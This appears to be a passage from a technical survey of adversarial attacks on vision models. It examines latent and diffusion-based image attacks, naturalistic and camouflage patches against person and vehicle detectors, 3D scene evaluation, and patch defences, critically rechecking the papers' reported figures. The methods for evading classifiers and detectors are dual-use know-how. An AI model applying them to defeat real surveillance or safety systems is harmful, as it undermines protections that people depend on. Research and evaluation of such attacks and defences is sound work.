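
$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\ell\big(f(t(G(z))),y\big)\big]\;+\;10\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\;|G(z)_i-x_i|-\tfrac{16}{255}\Big),$$

where *x* is the photograph, *n* is its number of pixel values and *ℓ* is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label *y*. Each step averages over four random transformations, which resize the picture to between 224 and 288 pixels and crop it near the centre. The decoder always outputs 256 pixels and classifiers usually expect 224, so most attacked images go through some resizing before classification.

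After every tenth step, the program also blurs the change made to the code so far, replacing each entry of the change with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. With the default settings, each blur reduces a checkerboard pattern to a third of its amplitude and leaves a uniform change as it is.

The second term of the loss applies the pixel budget as a penalty rather than a strict limit. A strict limit would require clipping the picture, and the decoder may not be able to produce the clipped picture from any latent code, so encoding and decoding it again can push pixels back over the limit. The penalty needs no clipping because its gradient passes through the decoder, as the attack loss's gradient does.

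However, the penalty for overshooting is small. If every pixel value overshoots by 0.05, or about 13/255, the penalty is 0.5. By comparison, the attack loss improves by 2.3 each time the probability of the correct label falls tenfold, and it keeps improving long after the surrogate starts misclassifying the picture. The attacker could clip the finished picture, but LTA outputs it unclipped.

### Transfer to other classifiers

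Shaar and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to fool a surrogate model, then tested the results on nine classifiers. Five are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small local filters. The other four are transformers or close relatives, which compare distant parts of the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 89.9%. The best baseline listed, P2FA, reached 83.4%. P2FA is a pixel attack that disrupts the surrogate's internal features.

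Both averages include the surrogate, on which both attacks scored 100%. The paper also reports an average of 82.7% for BFA, another feature attack, although BFA's nine individual results average 83.9%. Without the surrogate, LTA averages 88.7%, BFA 82.2% and P2FA 81.3%, so LTA's lead is still about 6.5 points.

LTA's entire lead comes from the transformers, where it averages 86.5% and BFA, the best baseline, averages 72.8%. On ViT-B/16, the hardest target, LTA reaches 71.3% and BFA 49.5%. On the four unseen convolutional networks, LTA averages 90.9%, less than BFA's 91.6% and P2FA's 94.5%.

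The team also tested five defences. Two are adversarial training and randomised smoothing. The other three purify the image before classification: HGD and NRP use trained networks to remove adversarial changes, and DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. The table gives ASR with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Defence | Best pixel attack | DiffAttack | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 46.5% | 57.6% |
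| HGD | 77.4% | 38.5% | 91.3% |
| NRP | 57.7% | 47.0% | 77.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | 32.9% | 40.6% | 64.1% |
| DiffPure | 29.4% | 35.5% | 63.9% |

LTA's lead is larger on defended classifiers than on undefended ones. The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because defences also cause mistakes on ordinary photographs and the paper has no row for unattacked images. All seven baselines score between 40.9% and 46.5% against adversarial training, which suggests that many of those misclassifications would have happened without an attack.

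### What each part trades

Shaar and colleagues switched the random transformations, the pixel penalty and the blur on and off, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Search | ASR | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (encode and decode only) | 10.2% | 25.98 dB | 0.118 |
| Latent search alone | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 0.369 |
| With penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB | 0.363 |
| With transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 dB | 0.387 |
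| With blur | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 0.204 |
| With transformations and penalty | 98.2% | 19.76 dB | 0.381 |
| With transformations and blur | 90.3% | 22.06 dB | 0.237 |
| With penalty and blur | 81.9% | 23.09 dB | 0.203 |
| All three (LTA) | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 0.235 |

The blur is the part that controls image quality. Adding it to the plain search raises PSNR by 3.1 dB and lowers ASR by 14.8 points. As the width of the blur rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the pictures improved and ASR fell from 97.8% to 82.3%.

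The transformations, which the paper calls the main driver of transfer, add only 1.3 points to the plain search. They add 8.3 points when the blur is on, and their main effect is to recover about half of the transfer lost to the blur.

The penalty has very little effect. It raises PSNR by 0.1 to 0.5 dB and changes ASR by at most 0.4 points. ASR stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as the budget varied from 4/255 to 32/255. If the budget were a real limit, an eightfold change would normally make a large difference to the attack.

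### Does the attack stay within 16/255?

The reported PSNR can answer this without access to the images. With pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(G(z)_i-x_i\big)^2\Big).$$

If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the average squared change is largest when every value changes by exactly that much. The lowest possible PSNR is therefore

$$-10\log_{10}\big((16/255)^2\big)=-10\log_{10}(0.003937)\approx 24.05\ \text{dB}.$$

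LTA's average PSNR is 22.26 dB. Any image within the budget would score at least 24.05 dB, so at least some images exceed it. The average corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 19.7/255, so the typical change is larger than the stated maximum.

The supplement lists PSNR for every method but does not explain how the team computed it. The bound holds whether they averaged PSNR over images or pooled the squared errors first, and whether they measured brightness alone or full colour. It could fail if they compared the output with a photograph of a different size, because resizing adds its own error.

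The autoencoder causes part of the excess. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any search gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or a root-mean-square change of 12.8/255. The squared error from this step alone is about 42% as large as that of the finished attack. The autoencoder loses most at edges and in fine texture, so many pixels have probably used up their budget before the first step of the search.

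Khine and colleagues' formula adds only the difference between two decoded pictures to the original photograph, which would remove the autoencoder's error. If that error is uncorrelated with the attack's change, LTA's PSNR would rise to about 24.7 dB, just above the bound, although individual pixels could still exceed the limit.

The baselines probably could not change the image as freely as LTA could. Shaar and colleagues ran them with recommended settings and do not state the baselines' budgets. The six pixel attacks have PSNRs between 24.9 and 27.8 dB, all consistent with a strict limit of 16/255. With ResNet-50, LTA's root-mean-square change is 1.7 times that of P2FA.

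The imbalance is greatest with VGG-16 as the surrogate. LTA also has its largest lead there, averaging 98.4% against 79.3% for the best baseline. Its PSNR is 18.75 dB, which corresponds to a change of 29.4/255, about twice the baseline's. The paper attributes the near-perfect transfer to VGG's simple and generic features, but the larger changes may explain much of it.

Besides the size of the pixel changes, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, is also a fair basis for comparing the attacks. With ResNet-50, LTA's LPIPS is 0.235, about the same as P2FA's 0.232 and lower than that of the other five pixel attacks. By this measure, LTA's better transfer to transformers doesn't come from greater visible damage. With VGG-16, its LPIPS rises to 0.320, which is worse than for five of the six pixel attacks. Running the baselines with larger budgets until they match LTA in both PSNR and LPIPS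 would show how much of its lead remains.

### Do low frequencies explain the transfer?

Shaar and colleagues have a different explanation for LTA's success. Any change to an image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad, gradual shifts in colour or brightness, and high frequencies are fine grain. For 100 images, they subtracted the photograph from the attacked version and measured the power at each frequency. LTA's changes were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of any baseline. They argue that fine-grained changes rely on quirks of one architecture, whereas broad changes affect features that many classifiers share.

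The idea is older than diffusion models. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes a search over 588 low-frequency components that succeeded on 95.5% of images, and concludes that adversarial images are much denser in that part of the space. But the advantage of such a search might come mainly from having fewer numbers to set.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks work well because of the frequencies themselves or because the search space is smaller. They restricted a standard attack to the low, middle or high frequencies of an image, or to a random selection, with the same number of components in each case. The low frequencies always worked best, so the smaller search space was not the reason.

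Sharma and colleagues' comparison with the unrestricted attack fits LTA's explanation less well. Low-frequency changes transferred better to defended classifiers, and leading defences from a 2017 competition were about as vulnerable to them as an undefended classifier was. But the restriction did not improve transfer between undefended classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences had mostly learned to resist fine-grained changes, because standard attacks produce those.

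With the two ResNet surrogates, most of LTA's results fit this pattern. LTA has a large lead against defences but none on undefended convolutional networks, the only kind of undefended target in the 2019 experiments. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it leads on all four unseen convolutional networks, but its changes are also largest with that surrogate. LTA also leads on undefended transformers with every surrogate, which doesn't fit the pattern either. Low frequencies may help an attack transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, or LTA's larger changes may explain the lead. Testing an equally large pixel attack restricted to low frequencies would help show which explanation is right.

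The blur removes the finest variations from the change to the code and cuts ASR by almost 15 points. This is a further reason to doubt that only broad changes transfer, since losing the fine variations should then do little harm. But the blur also makes the whole change smaller, so the ablation cannot show whether the drop comes from the lost detail or the smaller size.

### What eight people noticed

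Smooth changes can look less like damage than noise does, but they can still be easy to see. In Shaar and colleagues' study, eight participants saw 50 images from each of four attacks, along with 50 clean photographs. The table shows the share of images they judged original and two scores measured with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, and lower is better.

| Images | Judged original | PSNR | FID |
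|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 23.31 dB | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM (pixels) | 19.2% | 25.86 dB | 95.8 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.26 dB | 96.9 |
| P2FA (pixels) | 11.5% | 26.92 dB | 121.1 |

People noticed LTA's changes about as often as those of GI-FGSM, a pixel attack. The researchers call the study directional because it had so few participants. The gap between LTA and P2FA could easily be chance, but the one between LTA and DiffAttack is too large to dismiss as chance. Even DiffAttack's images passed far less often than clean photographs.

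Sharma and colleagues had already found that low-frequency changes are visible at a budget of 16/255, which many researchers had assumed would keep any change invisible. The eye partly averages away the differences when neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, but a whole region that changes in the same direction looks like a stain or a shift in shade.

The table also shows that PSNR is a poor predictor of what people notice. DiffAttack has a lower PSNR than either pixel attack, yet its images passed most often. FID ranks the four attacks in the same order as the participants did, but four attacks are too few to establish a rule.

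### How DiffAttack keeps the photograph recognisable

DiffAttack sets no limit on the change to the pixels or the latent. It inverts the photograph through five of 20 steps, then changes the resulting array 30 times, using a loss that includes two terms based on the denoising network's attention maps. A cross-attention map records how strongly each part of the image is linked to a word in the caption. For a photograph of a balloon, the map for "balloon" is high over the balloon and low elsewhere. The attack penalises the map's variance, which spreads the attention evenly over the picture. Chen and colleagues reason that changes that disrupt the large diffusion model should also transfer to other classifiers.

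The other term preserves the layout by penalising any difference from the unmodified photograph's self-attention maps, which record how each part of the image relates to the other parts.

In the experiments, most of the improvement over a pixel attack came from searching through the diffusion model. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a comparable pixel attack lowered the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 74.5%. Searching through the diffusion model lowered it to 66.5%, and adding the cross-attention term lowered it to 65.4%. Attacking the caption instead of the array gave more realistic images, but they transferred poorly, leaving accuracy at 80.1%.

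The controls on layout weaken the attack much more. Removing them, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, lowered average accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised FID from 63.9 to 96.2. DiffAttack's modest ASR in the comparison with LTA is therefore partly the result of favouring realism, and a version with weaker controls would be a closer match for LTA.

DiffAttack also did worse in Shaar and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its ASR in their tests was 29.4% on ViT-B/16 and 51.5% on MobileNetV2, compared with 51.2% and 77.1% when calculated from the accuracies in the DiffAttack paper. The two teams used different photographs and perhaps different copies of the classifiers. LTA would still lead by 14 to 20 points on these two targets if DiffAttack had matched its original results.

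### The memory cost of denoising

DiffAttack needs about 14.1 GB of graphics memory for a 224-by-224 image, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 GB for the pixel attacks in the same test. LTA leaves out the denoising network, so it does not need to store that network's internal values for every step. On the same hardware, LTA takes 38 seconds per image and DiffAttack takes 68, even though LTA makes five times as many updates. GI-FGSM takes half a second.

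Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, keep the denoising network but make each step exactly reversible, so that the program can recompute earlier arrays instead of storing them. They run two copies of the array, *p* and *q*, and update them in turn:

$$p'=a\,p+b\,\varepsilon(q),\qquad q'=a\,q+b\,\varepsilon(p').$$

Here *a* and *b* are fixed numbers for each step, and *ε* is the network's noise prediction. To undo the step, the program uses *p′* to compute *ε*(*p′*) and recover *q*, then uses *q* to recover *p*. It can compute both predictions, so it does not have to approximate them as ordinary DDIM inversion does. A further reversible step mixes the copies.

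With this change, peak memory falls from 37.9 to 13.1 GB and no longer grows with the number of steps. IDATA changes the array at step 20 of 50 and needs about as much memory as DiffAttack does for five steps. The average ASR barely changes, going from 67.1% to 67.3%.

IDATA also restricts the search to low frequencies. It splits the array into fine detail and coarse components, each of which summarises a two-by-two block, and changes only the coarse components. In the paper's ablation, this restriction lowers ASR from 67.3% to 65.0%, although the paper presents it as a way to improve transfer. It also lowers LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, so the restriction, like LTA's blur, improves picture quality but reduces transfer somewhat.

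Together with a penalty on LPIPS, this gives IDATA a small lead in transfer of 0.8 to 1.8 points over the next best method on four surrogates. Its lead is clearer against purification, since four purification methods lowered its ASR by an average of 6.2 points and DiffAttack's by 18.1.

Another way to save memory is to store only some of the intermediate values and recompute the rest, which gives the exact gradient. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, compared this with the shortcut used in BadPatch, which skips the denoising network when computing gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the exact gradient gave an average ASR of 88.0%, against 75.3% for the shortcut, and it also did better with the other three surrogates. The exact version used ten denoising steps instead of 50, so the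 gradient may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that BadPatch could find stronger patches with an exact gradient.

### Bounds and realism in the other attacks

Jiang and colleagues call their method adversary preferences alignment (APA), after the practice of tuning image generators to human preferences. The attacker has two preferences: the image should resemble the photograph, and other classifiers should misclassify it. A single search for both can strengthen the attack simply by degrading the image, which they describe as reward hacking.

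APA therefore first fine-tunes a small set of added weights in the diffusion model on the one photograph, so that the model reproduces it even from a disturbed array. It then freezes the model and searches for an adversarial image.

APA's second stage limits the change to each entry of the starting latent array to 0.4. This limit has no effect, because the search takes ten steps of 0.04 and so cannot change an entry by more than 0.4. APA also adds attack gradients to the noise predictions during denoising, and the limit does not apply to these.

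Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, used an adjustable bound to win a competition in which 13 teams tried to make deepfake detectors label synthetic images as real. Altering a synthetic image doesn't change its true label, because it is still synthetic. Their search starts with a bound of 0.05 and raises it gradually to at most 0.3, to distort the image as little as possible. The competition multiplied each success by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and is 1 for identical images.

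In a transfer test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the method reached an attack success rate of 100% with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.78. A traditional pixel attack with a similar SSIM of 0.79 succeeded only 15.4% of the time. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the pixel attack's success rate rose to 43.4%, but its SSIM dropped to 0.60.

The next table compares the five attacks. The realism scores come from tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and those for DiffAttack come from Pan and colleagues. A dash means the paper's main comparisons do not include a memory figure.

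| Attack | What the search changes | Main limit on the change | Peak memory | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | Array after 5 of 20 inversion steps | Penalty on changes in self-attention | 14.1 GB | LPIPS 0.137, FID 62.6 |
| APA, exact gradient | Fully inverted array | Ten steps of 0.04, after tuning the model to the photograph | – | LPIPS 0.23, SSIM 0.69 |
| Pei and colleagues | Array after 1 or 2 of 20 inversion steps | Latent bound rising from 0.05 to 0.3 | – | SSIM 0.78 |
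| LTA | Compressed photograph | Blur and soft pixel budget | – | LPIPS 0.235, SSIM 0.74 |
| IDATA | Coarse part of the array after 20 of 50 inversion steps | LPIPS penalty | 13.1 GB | LPIPS 0.133, FID 59.8 |

IDATA has the best LPIPS in the table, but its loss includes LPIPS, so the score partly measures how well the search minimized its own loss. Pan and colleagues also report that IDATA has the lowest FID of the diffusion attacks they tested, which is more independent evidence. Its FID is about three points lower than DiffAttack's, and a human study like the one for LTA would be needed to tell whether anyone can see the difference.

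Some automatic scores rate a picture without comparing it to the original photograph, so they do not measure faithfulness. Jiang and colleagues include one such score, for aesthetics, on which APA's attacked images scored 5.39 and the unmodified photographs 4.99.

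## Fitting an attack to its scene

An attack that alters a whole photograph keeps the photograph's own scene, but a printed patch can be moved to new surroundings, where it may stop fooling the detector. It may also look out of place, because a picture of a dog is easy to spot in a snowfield however well the generator drew it. Most experiments have tested only whether a finished patch still fools the detector in new photographs.

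### Testing a patch on new photographs

Hu and colleagues made dog patches for YOLOv4-tiny with two collections of photographs. One was INRIA, which they used in their main tests. The other was 1,646 pictures of people running, walking and dancing from the MPII Human Pose dataset, of which they kept 329 for testing. They trained a third patch on both collections. The table gives AP in percent:

| Training photographs | Tested on INRIA | Tested on MPII | Tested on both |
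|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 8.67 | 0.51 | 2.69 |
| MPII | 22.05 | 7.92 | 14.12 |
| Both | 18.45 | 6.32 | 11.68 |

The three patches rank in the same order in every column, and the INRIA patch is always the strongest, even on MPII. If training fitted a patch to particular scenes, each patch should be the strongest on the kind of photograph it was trained on. The patches therefore seem to differ in overall strength rather than in the scenes they suit.

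The difference in strength may not come from the training photographs. Each patch started from a different random code, and the starting code alone can shift AP by several points. The INRIA patch is also the headline patch, which had extra optimisation. On the INRIA photographs, an average run would have beaten the MPII patch by only about seven points. To isolate the effect of the training scenes, the researchers would have had to run the search from the same set of starting codes on each collection.

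Comparisons along a row avoid this problem because the patch stays the same. All three patches have a lower AP on MPII than on INRIA, which suggests that people in the MPII pictures are easier to hide. But Wang and colleagues later found the opposite for a GAN patch made for the same detector, with an AP of 13.7% on INRIA and 17.3% on 569 randomly chosen MPII pictures. Hu and colleagues had used MPII pictures of three selected activities and treated the detector's own output on clean images as the ground truth, so the choice of pictures or the scoring could explain the disagreement.

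Wang and colleagues also tested their BadPatch, which they had trained on INRIA, on 729 everyday scenes from the COCO dataset and 1,000 high-resolution photographs from the internet. The attack success rates on YOLOv4-tiny, in percent, were:

| Patch | INRIA | MPII | COCO | Internet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadPatch | 79.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 85.8 |
| GAN patch (Hu and colleagues) | 78.9 | 73.4 | 63.9 | 82.1 |
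| Generated picture (Lin and colleagues) | 75.0 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 79.4 |
| T-SEA (unconstrained) | 56.8 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 67.2 |

BadPatch clearly still works outside its training scenes. All four patches are weakest on COCO and strongest on the internet photographs, so a large part of the variation comes from the photographs rather than the patch. BadPatch's lead over the GAN patch grows from 0.2 points on INRIA to between 2.5 and 3.9 points on the other collections, which is modest evidence that it transfers better to new scenes.

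The comparison on the three new collections includes no grey patch or unoptimised source picture, so it is unclear how much of the 85.8% on the internet photographs is due to the search.

### Is a realistic picture inconspicuous?

In their surveys, Hu and colleagues asked people whether a patch looked natural, not whether it would stand out on someone's chest in a particular street. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether any natural image is suitable regardless of the object it covers. They also reviewed 20 papers that claimed a natural or stealthy attack and found that 11 had no experiment to support the claim.

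In one study, 126 people rated how natural a car looked in simulated images, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.93 without an attack and 2.77 with the most natural of five attacks. Using a cat as the picture on the car, instead of a bird, a Pikachu or a smiling face, raised the ratings by 5% to 8%, and a follow-up study linked the effect to how well the subject went with a car. Distance, viewing angle and light mattered more, and changing them raised the ratings by up to 34.73%.

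The background had no significant effect, but the simulation had only two backgrounds, and none of the five attacks was designed to match either. The result is therefore weak evidence against matching a patch to its surroundings.

### Taking the colours from the surroundings

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPGen*, make patches that look like camouflage instead of pictures. They first collect images of the surroundings, then use the K-means algorithm to group all the pixels into three clusters by colour. The algorithm assigns each pixel to the nearest of three centres, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. The final centres are the patch's three base colours, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃.

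The search then decides which base colour each pixel of the patch takes. For every pixel it adjusts three numbers between 0 and 1, *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, and colours the pixel

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} r_k\,c_k,\qquad r_k=\frac{m_k^{10}}{m_1^{10}+m_2^{10}+m_3^{10}}.$$

The tenth power exaggerates differences between the three numbers. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pixel is 99.4% the first colour. Choosing the colour with the largest number would give the search no gradient to follow, since a small change in the numbers would usually leave the pixel's colour unchanged. The formula gives nearly the same result, but its output changes smoothly with the numbers.

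The surroundings determine the pattern's colours and the attack loss determines their arrangement, so the search needs no penalty for conspicuous patterns. However, matching three colours doesn't guarantee a match in texture, and a blotchy pattern can stand out against a smooth wall of the same colours.

### Pattern against colour

To find out whether the arrangement or the colours matter more, Li, Liu and colleagues used the method of Thys and colleagues to make unrestricted patches for six detectors. They then replaced the colours of each patch with one of two sets of three, keeping the pattern. For comparison, they also arranged the same colours at random, or optimised the arrangement from scratch. Each patch covered 25% of the person's box in the INRIA photographs. The table shows the average AP when each patch attacked the detector it was made for:

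| Patch | First colour set | Second colour set |
|---|---|---|
| Random arrangement | 82.38% | 82.18% |
| Arrangement optimised from scratch | 48.04% | 48.15% |
| Finished patch, recoloured | 22.92% | 26.08% |

The average was 89.47% without a patch, 81.84% with a plain grey patch and 19.58% with the unrestricted patches in their original colours. A random arrangement of the new colours therefore works no better than grey, whereas recolouring a finished patch weakens it by only 3.3 or 6.5 points, so most of the attack's strength comes from the pattern.

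The researchers also cite the gap between 22.92% and 48.04% as evidence that pattern matters more than colour. This comparison is less convincing, because both patches use the same three colours and both have an optimised pattern. The search from scratch could in principle have found the recoloured patch but ended up 25 points worse, so the gap shows how poorly that restricted search worked.

Recolouring may be a quick way to adapt a patch to a new scene, since it keeps the pattern and swaps in the scene's colours without further optimisation. On average, this hardly affected transfer. For patches made for YOLOv4, the average AP over the six detectors was 38.64% before recolouring and 37.99% after. But when a patch made for YOLOv5s attacked YOLOv4, recolouring raised AP from 58.75% to 86.36%, making the patch less effective than a plain grey one.

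A bigger limitation is that the researchers picked the test colours at random instead of taking them from real scenes. The first set is a maroon, a bright green and a purple. A snowfield would probably yield three pale colours, giving the pattern much less contrast. Three identical colours would produce no pattern at all. The test therefore probably overstates how well recolouring works in drab surroundings. The paper shows people in camouflaged coats evading YOLOv5s in a snowfield and among shrubs, but gives no success rates.

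People rated the naturalness of a recoloured patch at 4.64 out of 7, against 1.73 for an unrestricted patch and 5.86 for an ordinary texture. The table labels the recoloured patch as using the first random colour set, so its rating can't show how well it would blend into a real scene.

### What a latent search would need

CAPGen does not use a pretrained generator. To adapt a picture to its surroundings in the same way, a latent search would need a sample of those surroundings, a measure of how well the picture matches them, and a generator that can produce a suitable picture. The losses used by Hu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues include no such measure. Their searches use photographs of scenes only to test whether the detector still finds the people.

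Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, show what the first two might look like. They restyle whole vehicles in photographs using Stable Diffusion and a ControlNet, an added network that steers the image with extra inputs such as outlines. They train the ControlNet for the attack, so this is not a search through a frozen generator. Their style loss compares the vehicle with a reference region:

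$$L_{\text{style}}=\sum_{l}\big\|\bar F_l(\text{vehicle})-\bar F_l(\text{reference})\big\|_1.$$

Here *F̄ₗ* is the average over the region of the layer-*l* features of a network that takes Stable Diffusion's compressed images as input. Averaging is necessary because the two regions differ in shape and position.

With the style loss alone, the model shifted the vehicle's colours during the attack to weaken the detector, and the loss hardly changed. Fang and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which keeps the colours close to those the model had produced before the attack. A latent search with only a style term might have the same problem.

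They tried two kinds of reference. One is the strip of pixels immediately around the vehicle, which suits a single photograph but would require a new paint job whenever the vehicle moves. The other is a feature typical of the type of scene, such as grass for a rural area. On COCO photographs, Faster R-CNN's AP for vehicles fell from 85.6% to 15.0% with the surrounding strip and to 16.6% with the typical feature. When participants chose which of three methods best matched the reference, they picked this method 53.1% of the time with the strip and 85.3% with the typical feature. In photographs taken from the ground, the strip is a poor guide because it often includes distant and unrelated objects.

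*DynamicPAE* (2024) describes a trained generator that produces a new adversarial image for the current scene in real time, whereas a printed patch can't change with the scene.

Adding a style term to the search over *z* would be easy, but the generator's subject might limit how much this helps. A BigGAN restricted to dogs can change the dog's coat or the background, but it can't generate a hedge. A diffusion model that starts from a chosen picture is less limited, because the attacker could choose a picture that already fits the scene.

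### Rebuilding the scene in 3D

Tests on photographs usually paste a flat patch into an existing image, so the camera can't move. Yuan and Zhang designed AdvScene, published in May 2026, to show how one fixed patch performs as the camera moves around a real scene. They use the term "operational envelope" for the set of viewing conditions in which the attack succeeds.

AdvScene first reconstructs the scene without the patch, using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. The researchers then choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise an ordinary flat patch for it.

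AdvScene next attaches the patch to the object in the reconstruction. The existing blobs lie on the object's surface but are often too coarse to reproduce the patch's fine pattern. New blobs can reproduce it, but they might form a layer that floats in front of the object and looks right only from the anchor view. AdvScene therefore recolours the existing blobs, adds new ones, and limits how far the new ones can move from the surface. It also penalises changes elsewhere in the scene, in the anchor view and in other views.

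To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each and rendered the reconstruction from the same camera positions. As a baseline, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a clean rendering. An attack succeeded if a classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. The table gives success rates in percent:

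| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat pasting | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
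| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

Flat pasting made its largest error in close views from the side, where the attack failed almost completely but the flat-pasting results did not show it. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch can keep its front-facing appearance in views where a real one would lose it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the printed patch worked 66.89% of the time from similar angles at one to three metres. The two rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects.

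Flat pasting also underestimated the attack in most other conditions. Its errors partly cancel in the overall rates, which is why its overall agreement with the photographs is as high as 93.54%. When the eight combinations of distance and angle are weighted equally, flat pasting is off by 19 points on average and AdvScene by 6. Beyond three metres, however, AdvScene overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 points and flat pasting is closer. Yuan and Zhang suspect that reconstruction errors matter more when the object is small in the image, and they base their main conclusions on nearer views.

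### How far the camera can move

Yuan and Zhang then applied AdvScene to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs taken around single objects, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo dataset. They made 2,457 images per scene by varying nine properties of the view, such as distance, height and zoom, with 91 values for each property and three noisy versions of each value. They changed one property at a time, so the results don't show the effect of moving the camera further away and to the side at once.

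Attacks that aimed for a particular label worked best near the anchor view and weakened quickly as the camera moved away from it. Attacks that only had to cause a mistake, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range. For these, the researchers subtracted the failure rate without a patch, because models also make mistakes on difficult views of clean objects. Rolling the camera had little effect, since the patch stays the same size and shape in the image. In the driving scenes, the range was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, failed over different ranges in the same scenes.

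Without transformations during optimisation, the patch had almost no effect away from the anchor view. Geometric transformations such as rotation, scaling and perspective considerably widened the range of views in which it worked, while blur or reduced camera quality alone did almost nothing. Strengthening the transformations beyond a certain point brought no consistent gain.

Hu and colleagues saw little benefit from training with transformations, but their training photographs already showed people at many sizes and positions. Yuan and Zhang optimised each patch for a single view, so the transformations were the only source of variety during optimisation.

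The same difference probably explains why Yuan and Zhang's patches did badly in new scenes. When they optimised a patch for a book in one scene and put it on books in others, its success rate fell almost to the rate without a patch. The person-hiding patches kept working on new collections, but they had been trained on hundreds of photographs and only had to suppress a detection, not produce a chosen label.

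AdvScene optimised the pixels of all its patches directly, so its experiments don't show whether naturalistic patches work over a narrower range of views. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Penalising large pixel values hardly narrowed the range of views, but that penalty doesn't make a patch look like a natural object. Testing the dog shirt would also require a different reconstruction method, because AdvScene assumes a mostly static scene and doesn't model bending surfaces such as a moving person's clothes.

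## How well defences cope with natural-looking patches

Almost every test of a patch so far has used an undefended detector. A real system might first check each image for patches. Most such checks look for something that does not belong in a photograph. A patch showing a generated dog is designed to look as if it belongs, so it should be harder to catch. Zheng and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark, which compares 11 defences under the same conditions.

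Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They used eight of the methods against every detector and the other five against one or two each, which produced 94 patches. Each patch appears in 1,000 images from the INRIA and COCO test sets, for a total of 94,000 images. Two of the eight methods search a latent space to produce natural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues made dog patches with the GAN method of Hu and colleagues, and Pomeranian patches with the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues.

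### How the defences work

Nine of the 11 defences find the suspected patch, paint over it and pass the image to the detector. They differ mainly in how they find the patch.

Some defences train a network on examples of patches. SAC trains a segmentation network to mark patch pixels, Adyolo adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector can report, and NAPGuard is a separate detector trained with natural-looking patches in mind. PAD needs no examples. It looks for regions that are unrelated in meaning to their surroundings and different in appearance, then outlines them with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. According to the supplement to *PAD* (2024), the program filters isolated spots out of its map of suspicious regions. On a 416-pixel image, the first filter is about 10 pixels wide and removes any spot narrower than that, which could include a patch on a distant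 person.

Other defences rely on known properties of patches. LGS detects abrupt changes between pixels, Jedi detects regions with dense, unpredictable detail, and Zmask detects unusually strong activations inside the network. A smooth picture of a dog might not trigger LGS or Jedi.

Generative defences model what ordinary images look like. NutNet splits the image into blocks, rebuilds them with an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce only clean images, and masks the blocks it rebuilds badly. DIFFender finds and repaints patches with a text-guided diffusion model. The newer *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the image with a diffusion model, then corrects the result with a detection step. Regeneration doesn't always remove an attack, as the Latent Transfer Attack's results against DiffPure showed.

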